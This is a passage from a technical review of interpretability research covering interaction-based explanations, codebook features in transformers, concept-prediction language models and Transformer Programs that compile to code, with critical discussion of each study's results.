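Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested this on image classifiers, on language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and on PointNet, a network that classifies 3D shapes. They measured interactions among ten words or phrases from each text, ten patches of each image, or nine parts of each shape. Ten units have 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions, and nine have 1,024. An interaction counted as salient if its effect exceeded about 2 percent of the typical difference in score between a fully visible and a fully masked input. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 depending on the model, and was not noticeably higher for larger models.

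When Zhang and colleagues kept only the 100 strongest interactions, the formula explained 99.7 percent of the variance in the scores across all masked versions (R² = 0.997), so the typical error was about 5 percent of the scores' standard deviation. The optimisation is designed to find sparse explanations, but it couldn't have found one this accurate for arbitrary scores, because matching 1,024 unrelated numbers exactly takes about 1,024 interactions.

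So the effects are sparse, but 100 effects replace 1,024 scores, a reduction of only about tenfold. They also explain only one word predicted from one prompt. Each new prompt requires another 1,024 runs of the model and has its own list of effects.

### Why a few interactions might be enough

Zhang and colleagues also try to explain the sparsity. For each number k, they average the score over all masked versions with exactly k visible units, and call the result v̄(k). They then assume two conditions:

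- Monotonicity: v̄(k) rises as k increases, so the network becomes more confident, on average, as it sees more of the input.
- Smoothness: the size of each rise changes only gradually. Formally, |v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| is at most C/n, where n is the number of units and C is a constant.

From these averages they derive an upper bound on the number of salient interactions:

U = M ÷ (η ε)

An interaction counts as salient if its strength exceeds the threshold ε. To get M, one adds up all the interactions of each size, letting positive and negative effects cancel, and finds the smallest total strength that fits the averages. η is the share of the interactions' full strength that survives this cancellation. Dividing M by η gives the full strength, and dividing that by ε gives the largest number of interactions that could be salient. If M is 1 and ε is 0.02, this bound is 125 when η is 0.4.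 When η is 0.01, it is 5,000, which is more than the number of interactions that exist.

Much therefore depends on η, which the two conditions don't determine. They constrain only the average scores, of which there are 11 for ten units. If one added random fluctuations to the individual scores that cancelled out among versions with the same number of visible words, both conditions would still hold, but most interactions could be large. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't derive η from theory. They measured an average of 0.376 in language models, where η was above 0.1 for 96.6 percent of inputs, and 0.247 in image classifiers, where it was above 0.1 for 86.9 percent. But calculating η requires the interactions, so the bound relies partly on measuring what it is meant to explain.

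An earlier proof by Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, used somewhat different conditions. It assumed monotonicity, no interactions above a certain size, and a limit on how quickly confidence falls as more words are removed. They tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each. Monotonicity held for 85 to 90 percent of the sentences. The models averaged 29 to 51 salient interactions out of 1,024, well below the theoretical bounds of 184 to 293. Sentences that violated monotonicity averaged 43 to 80, which is still few, so the condition evidently isn't necessary for sparsity.

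Ren and colleagues also list cases where sparsity fails. One is deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, which depends on every digit at once. Another is random noise in the output. An interaction among ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so its noise has 1,024 times the variance of the noise in a single score. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) criticize AND interactions in general for this problem, and report that it caused an earlier algorithm based on them to fail in practice. The Shanghai group estimates a small noise term for each masked input and removes it. This should help with small errors, but noise still grows just as quickly with the size of an interaction.

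### Whether the same interactions recur

A concept should appear in more than one input. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 50 photographs of faces with glasses and 100 3D models of motorbikes, in each of which people had marked nine parts, such as "left eye" or "front wheel". For each dataset, they made a dictionary of the 100 interactions that were most often salient. The dictionary covered an average of 83.0 percent of the salient interactions in a face and 68.7 percent of those in a motorbike.

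That is far better than chance, since 100 interactions are only about a tenth of those possible with nine parts. But the dictionaries appear to have been tested on the same inputs used to build them, which would raise the scores. The marked parts also make faces easy to compare, because every face has the same ones, such as a left eye, while sentences have no such fixed parts. When Shen and colleagues compared similar sentences in OPT-1.3B, a language model from Meta, the average similarity was 0.565 for the five strongest interactions and 0.416 for the 30 strongest.

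Chen and colleagues also looked for interactions that different models share. Their method extracts interactions from two models together and mainly penalises the larger of the two effects for each set of words. If one model has a strong interaction, the same interaction in the other model adds little to the penalty. They argue that shared interactions are more faithful, because patterns found in only one model are more likely to be overfitted.

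Using this approach, Zhang and colleagues found substantial overlap between two pairs of language models, strongest for single words and pairs of words. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models. For each prediction, a pair of models shared only 2 to 22 interactions, while 58 to 78 were not shared. In comparisons between the more advanced models, the shared interactions still accounted for 61 to 77 percent of the score.

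Positive and negative effects can cancel in these percentages. Suppose the shared interactions add up to +3, while the others contribute +5 and −4. The shared interactions then account for 3 out of 4, or 75 percent, although the others are three times as large when their signs are ignored. Lou and colleagues interpret the cancelling effects as noise specific to one model. That may be right, but effects that cancel on the full prompt can still matter when some of its words are missing.

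The procedure also favours agreement, both by rewarding overlap and by choosing a target word that both models consider likely. Older models such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B still overlapped less, so the procedure doesn't guarantee a high score. There is probably some real similarity in which words these models rely on, but the percentages are a poor estimate of how much.

It is also unclear how many of the interactions should be called concepts. In one of Lou and colleagues' examples, "strong" and "spatial" together raise the score of "variation" by 0.87, and "strong spatial variation" makes sense as a phrase in a technical text. In another, "virtually" and "virginia" raise the score of "min" by 0.19. A person can see exactly which words trigger the effect without learning what, if anything, the combination represents in the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the phrases may differ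 from human intuition.

### The choice of units and masks

Every number in the analysis depends on how a word is hidden. If a different neutral vector lowered the score for "good" alone from 2.0 to 1.0, the interaction in "not good" would change from −3.3 to −2.3, even with the same model and phrase. Shen and colleagues used the model's padding token, while Zhang and colleagues used a baseline embedding intended to carry no information. For 3D shapes, they moved the points of a masked part to the centre of the object. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), a more general treatment of such methods, warns that some models may have no input that represents absence, in which case this kind of interaction may be unsuitable.

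The choice of units also limits what the analysis can find. In the image experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer's output into 25 blocks, chose the ten with the strongest activity, and left the other 15 visible throughout. In the language experiments, Lou and colleagues picked ten meaningful words at random from each prompt. The analysis can't separate out an interaction involving a word outside the ten, so it includes that interaction's effect in the others.

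Ten units is a small input for a language model, but the number of runs doubles with each additional unit. Twenty units would take about a million runs, and 30 about a billion. Kang and colleagues' SPEX avoids this by choosing masks according to an error-correcting code, which lets it search for a small number of strong interactions without trying every combination. It handles about 1,000 units and reconstructs model outputs up to 20 percent better than methods that score each word separately. In one test with 128 sentences of context, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer.

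This is independent evidence that a few combinations often dominate an output, even for long inputs. But SPEX assumes sparsity and can fail without it. It also uses a different kind of building block, whose effect changes sign depending on whether an odd or even number of the words in a set are masked. Expressing a single AND of three words takes eight of these blocks. The number of "concepts" in a prediction therefore depends partly on which building blocks one uses to describe it.

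### A concept with no place in the network

Interactions depend only on the output a model gives for each input. If a transformer and a lookup table gave the same scores for all 1,024 masked versions of a prompt, they would have the same interactions, even though the lookup table has no hidden states. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage. They argue that interactions may be more fundamental than individual neurons, because interactions belong to the network as a whole and transfer between models in a way that neurons don't.

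But it also means that "intermediate concept" has a different meaning here than it does for codes, features, or words in grammatical roles. The −3.3 for "not good" is a contribution to the final score. It doesn't specify a vector at any layer, so a replacement test would have nothing to put back into the model. The list of interactions can stand in for the whole network only when calculating one word's score on masked versions of one prompt.

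*Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs* defines interactions between components of a network's intermediate features instead of between input words, which locates the interactions inside the network. The components are still continuous, however, so describing how they combine does not replace them with discrete concepts.

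## Language models trained to use learned codes

A codebook has a definite place in the network, unlike an interaction between input words, and the layers after it have to work with whatever it passes on. Tamkin and colleagues inserted codebooks into already trained transformers and continued training with the codebooks in place, so that the codes and the rest of the network could adapt to each other.

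### Where the codebooks sit

Each codebook normally holds 10,000 codes. It applies layer normalisation to the incoming vector, then outputs the sum of the k codes closest to that vector in direction. A loss term keeps the chosen codes close to the vectors they replace. This term updates only the codes, because Tamkin and colleagues found that it could damage the model's abilities if it also updated the rest of the network.

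The codebook for an attention head is just before the matrix that maps the head's output into the residual stream. The codebook for an MLP is just after the MLP, before its output joins the residual stream. The residual stream has no codebook.

Where the codebooks are determines how much of the network stays continuous. If only the attention heads or only the MLPs have them, the other components still add ordinary continuous vectors to the hidden state. If both have them, a token's hidden state is the sum of its fixed embedding and a set of codes, some multiplied by fixed matrices. Each block still computes with real numbers, but this affects the hidden state only through the choice of codes.

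With this design, a model with four layers and four heads per layer has 20 codebooks. If each codebook passes on one code, the token and 20 indices determine the model's final hidden state. Such a model meets the strictest of the five standards set out at the start, because later layers receive only the codes and the token. Tamkin and colleagues trained one on an artificial task.

### A machine with a hundred states

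A finite-state machine is a set of states with rules for which state may follow which. The one in this experiment had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each could lead to ten others, which were chosen at random and were equally likely to come next. A walk through the states 18, 00 and 39 became the text "180039". A model trained on such text has to group the digits into pairs, learn which ten states may follow each state, and write the digits of one of them. The transformer used vectors of 128 numbers, so it couldn't give each combination of a state and a following digit its own dimension.

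| Codebooks on | Codes chosen by each | Next digit correct (%) | Valid transitions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 46.36 | 96.77 |
| Attention heads | 1 | 46.33 | 96.39 |
| Heads and MLPs | 1 | 45.27 | 63.65 |
| Heads and MLPs | 4 | 46.04 | 76.32 |
| Heads and MLPs | 16 | 46.32 | 91.53 |
| Heads and MLPs | 128 | 46.38 | 95.82 |

Tamkin and colleagues analyzed the model in the third row because one code per codebook is the easiest to read. But that model made valid transitions only 63.65 percent of the time, compared with 96.77 percent without codebooks. Random guessing would give 10 percent, so the codes still hold much of the machine's structure.

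The usual measures barely show this damage. Accuracy on the next digit fell by about one point, and the loss rose from 1.179 to 1.269, which raises perplexity by only 9 percent. Using more codes restored nearly all of the performance, but with 128 codes from each codebook, a vector's description has as many entries as the vector has numbers.

The codes were often easy to name. Those in the first MLP layer stood for single digits, which explains why only 11 were in use. In the other three MLP layers, some codes fired on the second digit of one state. For example, code 2543 fires on the 0 in 40. Others fired on a digit only when it followed a particular state. The machine allows 686 such combinations of state and digit.

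To measure how well a code detects its state, Tamkin and colleagues calculated its precision, the share of its activations that are correct. They compared it with the most precise neuron for the same state, setting the neuron's threshold so that it caught the same share of cases as the code. The codes averaged 97.1 percent precision and the best neurons 70.5 percent. This is good evidence that the codes separate features that neurons mix together. But the superposition hypothesis predicts that single neurons will do badly, and a sparse autoencoder's features would have been a stronger baseline.

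Some heads had codes that each covered all states beginning with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although these states have nothing else in common. Other codes had no apparent pattern. Codes also became less specific in later layers, where several states often shared one. States that shared a code tended to have much more similar continuations than randomly paired states. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the later layers are starting to predict what comes next rather than identify the current state. If so, the natural name for one of these codes might describe the output instead of the input.

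They also tested whether the codes control the model's predictions. In 500 random transitions, they replaced the codes for one state with those for another. Replacing the codes in the MLP layers moved the predicted probabilities almost all the way to those the model gives for the other state. Changing a single MLP layer, or only the attention heads, had a much smaller effect, so the model apparently stores the same information in several places. The test compared the results with the model's own predictions for the other state, not with the machine's actual rules, so a swap could get a perfect score even where those predictions were wrong.

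### Codes in ordinary text

For ordinary text, Tamkin and colleagues used a one-layer, 21-million-parameter model of children's stories and the 24-layer Pythia-410M, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles. The table shows the Wikipedia results. The third column gives the total number of codes chosen for each token across all the codebooks in one layer.

| Model | Codebooks on | Codes per layer | Still continuous | Next token correct (%) |
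|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | Nothing | – | Everything | 50.52 |
| 410M | Heads | 128 | MLP outputs | 46.68 |
| 410M | Heads | 1,024 | MLP outputs | 48.44 |
| 410M | MLPs | 100 | Head outputs | 42.47 |
| 410M | MLPs, in 16 parts | 1,024 | Head outputs | 48.46 |
| 160M | Nothing | – | Everything | 46.75 |

They studied the model in the second row most closely. It has eight codes for each of its 16 heads, and its accuracy is about the same as that of a model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks. Adding the codes therefore lowers accuracy roughly as much as making the model 60 percent smaller. Loss rose from 2.41 to 2.74, which is a 39 percent increase in perplexity. That is a moderate increase for so narrow a bottleneck, but the bottleneck covers only the attention heads. The table has no ordinary-text results for a model with codebooks on both heads and MLPs, the arrangement that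 hurt the state-machine model's performance most.

Codebooks reduced accuracy less on children's stories. With eight codes per head, accuracy was 57.91 percent, compared with 59.27 percent for the same model trained further without codebooks. With 100 codes on the MLP, it was 59.47 percent, so accuracy did not fall.

For Wikipedia, Tamkin and colleagues found separate codes for months after a preposition, names beginning with B, years in the 2000s and units of area. In the stories, they found codes for fire, fighting and negative emotions. Most codes in one-layer models made sense to them, but many in larger models did not. They suggest trying larger codebooks, since larger models presumably represent more features.

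Even a code with a clear theme can be hard to check against the text. The code for fighting may fire on "the" but not on the word "quarrel" beside it. Tamkin and colleagues think the network can store information at a neighbouring token and retrieve it later through attention. If so, a test that requires a code to fire on exactly the right word will score the code too low.

They ran such a test on codes with simple meanings, writing a search pattern for each, such as one that matches any four-digit year beginning with 2. The codes' average precision was more than 30 percent higher than that of the best neurons. They acknowledge that this favours the codes, because they wrote the patterns to fit codes they had already understood. The test also leaves out the codes nobody understood, so it can't show how much of the model is readable. Even if every code had a name, describing how the 410M model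 processes one token would take 3,072 codes.

The argument for using codes instead of features that vary in strength is mostly theoretical. One direction can carry several meanings at different strengths. For example, if x is the direction's strength, a network can compare the values x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7. The first is largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. The network can therefore switch among three behaviours depending on x, which a name for the direction wouldn't convey. A code is either present or absent, so it has no weak activations in which information could be hidden.

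But codes can be ambiguous in other ways. Several features may share one code, as the states did in the later layers. A feature may also be represented only by a combination of codes. For example, codes 1 and 2 together might mean happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together mean cars. Tamkin and colleagues expect that choosing codes by simple similarity makes elaborate combinations hard to learn, but they did not measure this. They also share the worry that codes can't easily express degree, such as how positive a sentence is, though a model could use several codes for different levels.

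### Steering by codes

To find codes that control the topic, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that fire on more than half the tokens in a passage, then kept those whose other examples shared a theme. They switched these codes on at every token as the model generated text. They either replaced the least similar of the eight active codes in the topic code's codebook with the topic code, or replaced all eight with copies of it.

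Steering with the codes for football raised the share of texts mentioning the topic from 7.5 percent to 47.5 percent in the first version and 95 percent in the second. For video games, the share rose from 2.5 percent to 55 and 75 percent, respectively. Given the opening "The war was fought", the steered model described a video game and its reviews. In the children's stories, replacing just one code in each of the relevant codebooks raised the share mentioning fire from 2.5 to 100 percent and dragons from 2.5 to 65 percent. The topic often appeared many words later, where it fitted the story.

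The effects are large, but the measurements are rough. A text counted as being about video games if it contained "game", and about football if it contained a word such as "player" or "league". All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests only 40 texts per condition. Tamkin and colleagues also describe the steered stories as often incoherent, although the stories usually introduce the topic grammatically.

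They say one advantage of codes is that a user can switch one on without having to find the right strength, whereas adding a feature vector requires finding it. The first version of the experiment supports this. In the second version, however, the eight different codes that the codebook normally adds up are replaced with eight copies of one code, which makes that code's contribution eight times as strong. The highest success rates therefore come partly from increasing the strength.

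Codebooks also make a model slower, because each one compares its input with thousands of codes. Text generation slowed by 35 to 69 percent, depending on model size and whether a fast search method found the nearest codes. The 410M model produced 14.8 tokens per second without codebooks, 7.2 with codebooks and the fast search, and 4.6 with codebooks and an ordinary search.

### Finding codes and training a model to use them

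With codes trained only to reconstruct its vectors, the frozen 410M model had a next-token accuracy of just 28.35 percent. Reconstruction treats every part of a vector as equally important, including parts the model never uses. Training the codes to improve the model's predictions instead, with the network still frozen, raised accuracy only to 31.22 percent. Training the network as well raised it to 46.16 percent (the main results list 46.68 for this design). The change of objective thus accounts for about three of the 18 points between the worst and best versions, and training the network accounts for about 15.

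Depth probably makes the collapse worse. In the one-layer story model, codes fitted by reconstruction lowered accuracy only from 56.22 to 51.73 percent. In a 24-layer model, each codebook after the first layer receives states that earlier codebooks have distorted, so the errors can accumulate.

The gap matters for anyone looking for codes in an existing model. A group of hidden states may be real and easy to name, but the network can still depend on differences within the group. A frozen network cannot stop depending on them, whereas training with codebooks pushes a network to carry whatever information it needs in the choice of code. The model never had to run on codes fitted to recorded states, such as those of VQLC and CLVQ-VAE, so their readable themes are not evidence that it could.

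The version trained to use codes inherits a good deal from the original model, since the same design trained from random weights reached only 38.53 percent. But Tamkin and colleagues didn't test whether the two networks solve the problem in the same way, so the new version's success doesn't show that the original was discrete.

In their 2026 survey, Gao and colleagues note that the results on codebooks come from relatively small models and few tasks, and they call behaviour at larger scale an open question. Outside language modelling, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, studied codebooks in agents that learn to predict their surroundings in a simulated environment called Crafter. They found that the codes had inconsistent meanings, weren't reliably unique and did little to separate concepts. A result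 from one environment is weak evidence about language models, but it does count against assuming that codes will be readable just because they are discrete.

More recent work uses codes for other purposes. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) uses them for reasoning steps, with a decoder that turns them back into text. Two other projects train a language model to predict concepts as well as words.

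### Predicting the next four tokens as a concept

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConceptLM, which makes a rough prediction of the next four tokens before predicting them one at a time. Near the start of the network, the model averages the hidden states of each group of four tokens. Two extra transformer layers take these averages as input and predict the next one. The model then adds this prediction to the hidden states from which it predicts the next four tokens.

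The model uses the codes when it makes its prediction. It divides the vector into segments, 12 in a model with 160 million parameters, and each segment has its own codebook of 64 codes. For each segment, the model assigns a weight to every code and passes on the weighted sum. For example, if a segment had the toy codes A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the model would pass on (0.6, 0.1), which isn't any of the three codes.

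Despite the title, the later layers receive continuous input. The training target is continuous too, because the model minimises the squared distance between its prediction and the actual average of the next four hidden states. It picks the nearest code only to train the codebooks. The ordinary hidden states also continue through the network unrestricted.

The codebooks may hardly limit the prediction either. In the 160M model, each segment has 64 numbers and 64 codes. The paper's description of the weights leaves open whether they can take any value or are probabilities that add up to 1. If they can take any value, a weighted sum of the codes can generally produce any vector. If they are probabilities, the sum has to lie between the codes, but it still varies continuously.

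Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-based models on 8 billion tokens. They compared these with ordinary models, with models that had two extra ordinary layers to match the number of parameters, and with ContextLM, an earlier design that also works with groups of tokens but doesn't predict codes. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on nine standard tests.

| Size | Ordinary | Extra layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
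|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355M | 40.6 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 42.3 |
| 774M | 42.8 | 42.8 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| 1.5B | 43.9 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 45.1 |

ConceptLM clearly improves on the ordinary models, and Liu and colleagues calculate that it matches the largest of them with 76 percent of the training tokens. But ContextLM gets most of this benefit. At the two larger sizes, the codes add only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance.

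An ablation supports the same conclusion. In a 160M model based on Pythia, removing both the concept-prediction loss and the codebook loss, while keeping the architecture, lowered average accuracy from 40.3 to 39.6 percent and left perplexity on general text unchanged at 12.64. When Liu and colleagues added concept layers to Llama 3.1-8B and trained it on another 9.6 billion tokens, it averaged 47.6 percent on four tests, compared with 47.5 percent for the original architecture with the same extra training. The design does at least require little extra computation, because its additional layers process only a quarter as many positions. Training took 71 hours, compared with 80 for a version with two extra ordinary layers.

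The evaluation concentrates on performance, so it gives little reason to call the codes concepts that a person can name and check. Liu and colleagues also examined how often the model uses each code and found that nearly all of them were in use. But 12 segments with 64 codes each allow about 4.7 × 10²¹ combinations, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ strings of four tokens. The model could therefore give every such string its own combination and leave most combinations unused. With so many combinations, a person would have to find meaning in the codes for individual segments, and the training doesn't encourage those codes to be meaningful.

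### Borrowing concepts from a smaller model

CoCoMix, introduced by Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, starts with concepts that people are more likely to be able to read. These concepts come from an existing sparse autoencoder for the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The autoencoder represents the model's middle-layer hidden state with 32 active features out of 32,768.

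For each token in the training text, they estimated how much every feature affected GPT-2's prediction of the actual next token. The estimate is the feature's strength, before weak features are set to zero, multiplied by the gradient of the loss. The four highest-scoring features became labels. The new model learns to predict the next token and also to predict these labels from its own hidden state at an early layer.

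The model then keeps its highest concept scores, sets the rest to zero, and uses a learned matrix to compress them into one vector. It inserts this vector right after the token's hidden state, so the remaining layers process h₁, c₁, h₂, c₂ and so on. Although the labels are discrete, the concept vector is continuous because it depends on the size of each score. The token's full hidden state also passes through the remaining layers. Gao and colleagues therefore class CoCoMix as a hybrid with a side channel, and *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes it as interspersing continuous tokens with ordinary ones.

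A model with 1.38 billion parameters trained with CoCoMix needed 21.5 percent fewer tokens to match the perplexity of ordinary training on 200 billion tokens. In runs of 20 billion tokens, CoCoMix raised average accuracy on five tests from 48.7 to 49.7 percent in a model of that size, and from 42.7 to 42.9 percent in one with 69 million parameters. Ordinary distillation, which trains the new model to imitate GPT-2's predictions, reached 49.1 and 42.8 percent. CoCoMix's features also came from GPT-2, yet they helped a model more than ten times its size.

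CoCoMix needs fewer training tokens than ordinary training but more computation. In the largest model, the concept vectors enter after about six of the 24 layers, so the other 18 process twice as many vectors. By a rough count, each training token then takes about 70 percent more computation, which outweighs the reduction in tokens. Tack and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation. To check whether it explains the gain, they inserted learned vectors without any concept information at the same points in a 69M model. CoCoMix did better, so the concepts contribute something.

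Discreteness may be part of the reason. The new model did worse when it had to predict GPT-2's whole hidden state instead of selected features. Tack and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder filters out noise. But the two versions also used different loss functions, and the features were chosen partly by using the actual next token, which can't influence a raw hidden state. Training was less efficient when features were chosen only by how active they were, so the selection method accounts for at least some of the benefit.

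The evidence that people can read and control the concepts consists of a few examples. Tack and colleagues strengthened or weakened six concepts in a 386M model, using two prompts. After "The best platform for buying tickets is the", strengthening a concept for website addresses made the model name Ticketmaster.com, and strengthening one for politics and law produced a passage about the White House. A less convincing example used the prompt "Latent concept modeling is a". Adjusting a concept related to phones produced text about a relational database that didn't mention phones, while adjusting the same feature in GPT-2 produced advice about Android devices.

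Tack and colleagues count these results as successes but give no overall success rate. The examples show that some borrowed concepts keep roughly their old meaning in the new model, but they can't show how much of a prediction depends on the concepts, because later layers can always get information from the unrestricted hidden states.

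## Transformers that can be rewritten as programs

Continuous information can bypass a network's concepts unless its hidden states contain only discrete values. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes a transformer with this property. Each hidden state is a list of named variables with a few possible values each, and the trained network can be automatically converted into Python code that gives the same answers. Codebook models, by contrast, still do ordinary arithmetic on their codes. Friedman and colleagues' transformer is most similar to the one Smolensky and colleagues built by hand, except that it has to learn its rules through training.

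### Variables and lookup tables

In a Transformer Program, each component appends its output to the residual stream as a new variable instead of adding it to the numbers already there. A variable with k possible values takes up k numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. A model with two layers, one attention head per layer and k = 10 ends up with four variables (the token, its position and one output per head), which take up 40 numbers.

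Each attention head compares one variable of the current token with one variable of the other tokens, then copies a third variable from the token that matches. A k × k table of zeros and ones defines which values match. Each row contains a single 1, so every value of the first variable matches exactly one value of the second. If several tokens match, the head copies from the closest, and if none does, it copies from the marker at the start of the text.

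A second type of head counts matching tokens. The MLPs are lookup tables that map the values of two variables to a new value. A final linear classifier adds up learned scores for the variables and picks the answer with the highest total. These scores are real numbers, but every intermediate value is discrete.

Friedman and colleagues illustrate the design with strings of alternating letters and numbers that end in a letter. The model has to output the number that followed that letter earlier, so the answer for "a1b2b2a" is 1. The first head learned to copy the preceding token into a new variable, here called `previous`. The second head amounts to this:

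Some transformers can be rewritten as programs that a person can read. In such a program, an attention head could become a function that compares the current token with a previous one. If the tokens are "a", "b", "c" and "d", the function might return true only when the two tokens are the same.

source = closest_match(tokens, previous, match)
answer = [tokens[i] for i in source]
```

For the example, the variables are:

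| Variable | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| `previous` | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The last token is "a", so the head attends to the only position where `previous` is "a", which is the second, and copies its token, 1. The learned program was right on every test example. Earlier research had found the same two-step pattern, known as an induction head, in ordinary transformers.

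### Training discrete choices

Gradient descent can't adjust a table of zeros and ones directly, for the same reason that it can't adjust the choice of a code. Friedman and colleagues therefore give every option a learned score s and train with a blurred choice among the options:

weight of option i = exp((sᵢ + gᵢ) ÷ τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + gⱼ) ÷ τ)

Here g is random noise, which makes training try different options, and τ is a temperature. Without the noise, two options with scores of 1.0 and 0.5 get weights of 0.54 and 0.46 when τ is 3, and practically 1 and 0 when τ is 0.01. Training lowers τ from 3 to 0.01, and afterwards the model uses the highest-scoring option for every choice.

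The code is faithful to this final, discrete network, which can be much worse than the blurred one. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained such models to add numbers of one or two digits. Partway through training, one blurred model got 90.5 percent of the sums right, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2 percent. With further training at lower temperatures, the model ended at 56.1 percent.

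### What the programs solved

The main tests were seven small algorithmic tasks with inputs of at most eight tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks. Friedman and colleagues counted correct output tokens. Lee and colleagues trained new models and also counted fully correct answers. The table shows the best models' results, in percent, and the length of the original programs after automatic shortening.

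| Task | Tokens correct (Friedman) | Tokens correct (Lee) | Whole answers correct (Lee) | Lines of code (Friedman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 713 |
| Count each symbol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 160 |
| Count symbols that are equally frequent | 98.4 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 635 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 | 666 |
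| Check brackets, one type | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 892 |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.1 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 733 |

Even the perfect scores miss errors, because they come from samples. Lee and colleagues found that their sorting program turned six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s. Their counting program answered "six" for seven copies of the same symbol. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly, but the classifier had no label for seven because the training examples never required that answer. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, all five retrained models were right on all 335,922 possible inputs. Any network this small could be tested exhaustively, so the readable code mainly helped with the diagnosis.

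The approach also works to some extent on ordinary text. Friedman and colleagues represented each of 10,000 words by four variables with 32 values each, and trained a program to label names of people, places and organisations in news stories. Its F1 score was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a small standard transformer and 66.2 for always choosing a word's most common label. But in three of four text classification tasks, the program was at most 1.2 points better than a method that ignores word order, so those results provide little evidence about whether discrete states can support complicated language processing.

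### Exact code that is hard to read

The conversion guarantees that the code matches the discrete network, which is more than any method for explaining an existing model has achieved. The code may still be hard to understand, though. A person can write a program that reverses a string using two layers with one head each, whereas the best learned program for this task used three layers with eight heads each and was 713 lines long.

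One sorting program of about 300 lines relies on a collection of heuristics. For example, one head checks for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling most of the later ones, and raises that number's score if it is present. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such a program is better understood as many small readable functions than as a single algorithm.

Lee and colleagues examined two programs for ranking symbols by frequency, each more than 2,000 lines long with 96 attention heads and MLPs. They could trace individual mistakes but couldn't work out the full algorithm of either program. For example, given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program output 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1 because a correct count of the 4s lowered the score for 3 much more than the score for 4.

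The variables can also be obscure. In the program for labelling names, one value of a word variable covers "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", but another covers "during", "leader", "quoted" and "manager". The second value is discrete, and the code shows exactly where the program uses it, but it has no obvious name.

### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026; a separate group from Quanshi Zhang's) keeps the discrete wiring but lets each variable be an ordinary real number. In its Discrete Transformer, each attention head copies one number from the current position or an earlier one. Small MLPs each read two variables and output one number, and the final answer is a weighted sum of all the variables. As the temperature falls, each component comes to read only particular variables, and each head comes to copy from a single position.

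Because the MLPs aren't lookup tables, the extraction software has to infer the code from their behaviour. It checks whether each head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each MLP, it records inputs and outputs and searches for a formula that fits them (symbolic regression). Starting from the final sum, it then drops variables with very small weights and replaces the others with their formulas until only the inputs remain.

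One task is to tell whether exactly one of the last two bits, a and b, is 1. The extracted program computes

m = 3.57(a − 0.41)(b − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56m + 0.17a + 0.17b

Multiplying this out gives roughly a + b − 2ab, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. With the rounded coefficients shown here, the program outputs 0.995 instead of 1 for different bits. The unrounded program is typically off by about a millionth, so it is a very close fit rather than an exact conversion.

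The experiments compare the Discrete Transformer with MIPS, a 2024 method that extracts programs from recurrent networks after converting their hidden states to integers. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, programs from the Discrete Transformer were perfect on 20 and those from MIPS on 21. The Discrete Transformer's four imperfect scores were 99 percent on adding binary numbers, 98 percent on checking brackets, 67 percent on the div_3 task and 2 percent on the magnetic task. MIPS also failed on the last three.

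The Discrete Transformer handles continuous quantities better than MIPS. It managed five tasks that MIPS can't, such as moving averages and damped oscillations, with typical errors between 0.0000004 and 0.009. It could do so because each of the separate, traceable quantities in its hidden state can hold any number, not just discrete values.

The benchmark also suits the method. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes. In tasks that require memory, the model can read earlier outputs, so a short formula is often enough. For a simulated spring, for example, the method found that each output is the previous one minus the one before that, plus the current input. When the researchers hid those two earlier outputs, the method found an equivalent rule using the output from three steps back. This is good evidence that the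 wiring can be steered towards different solutions, but only for rules short enough to write on one line.

### Expression or training

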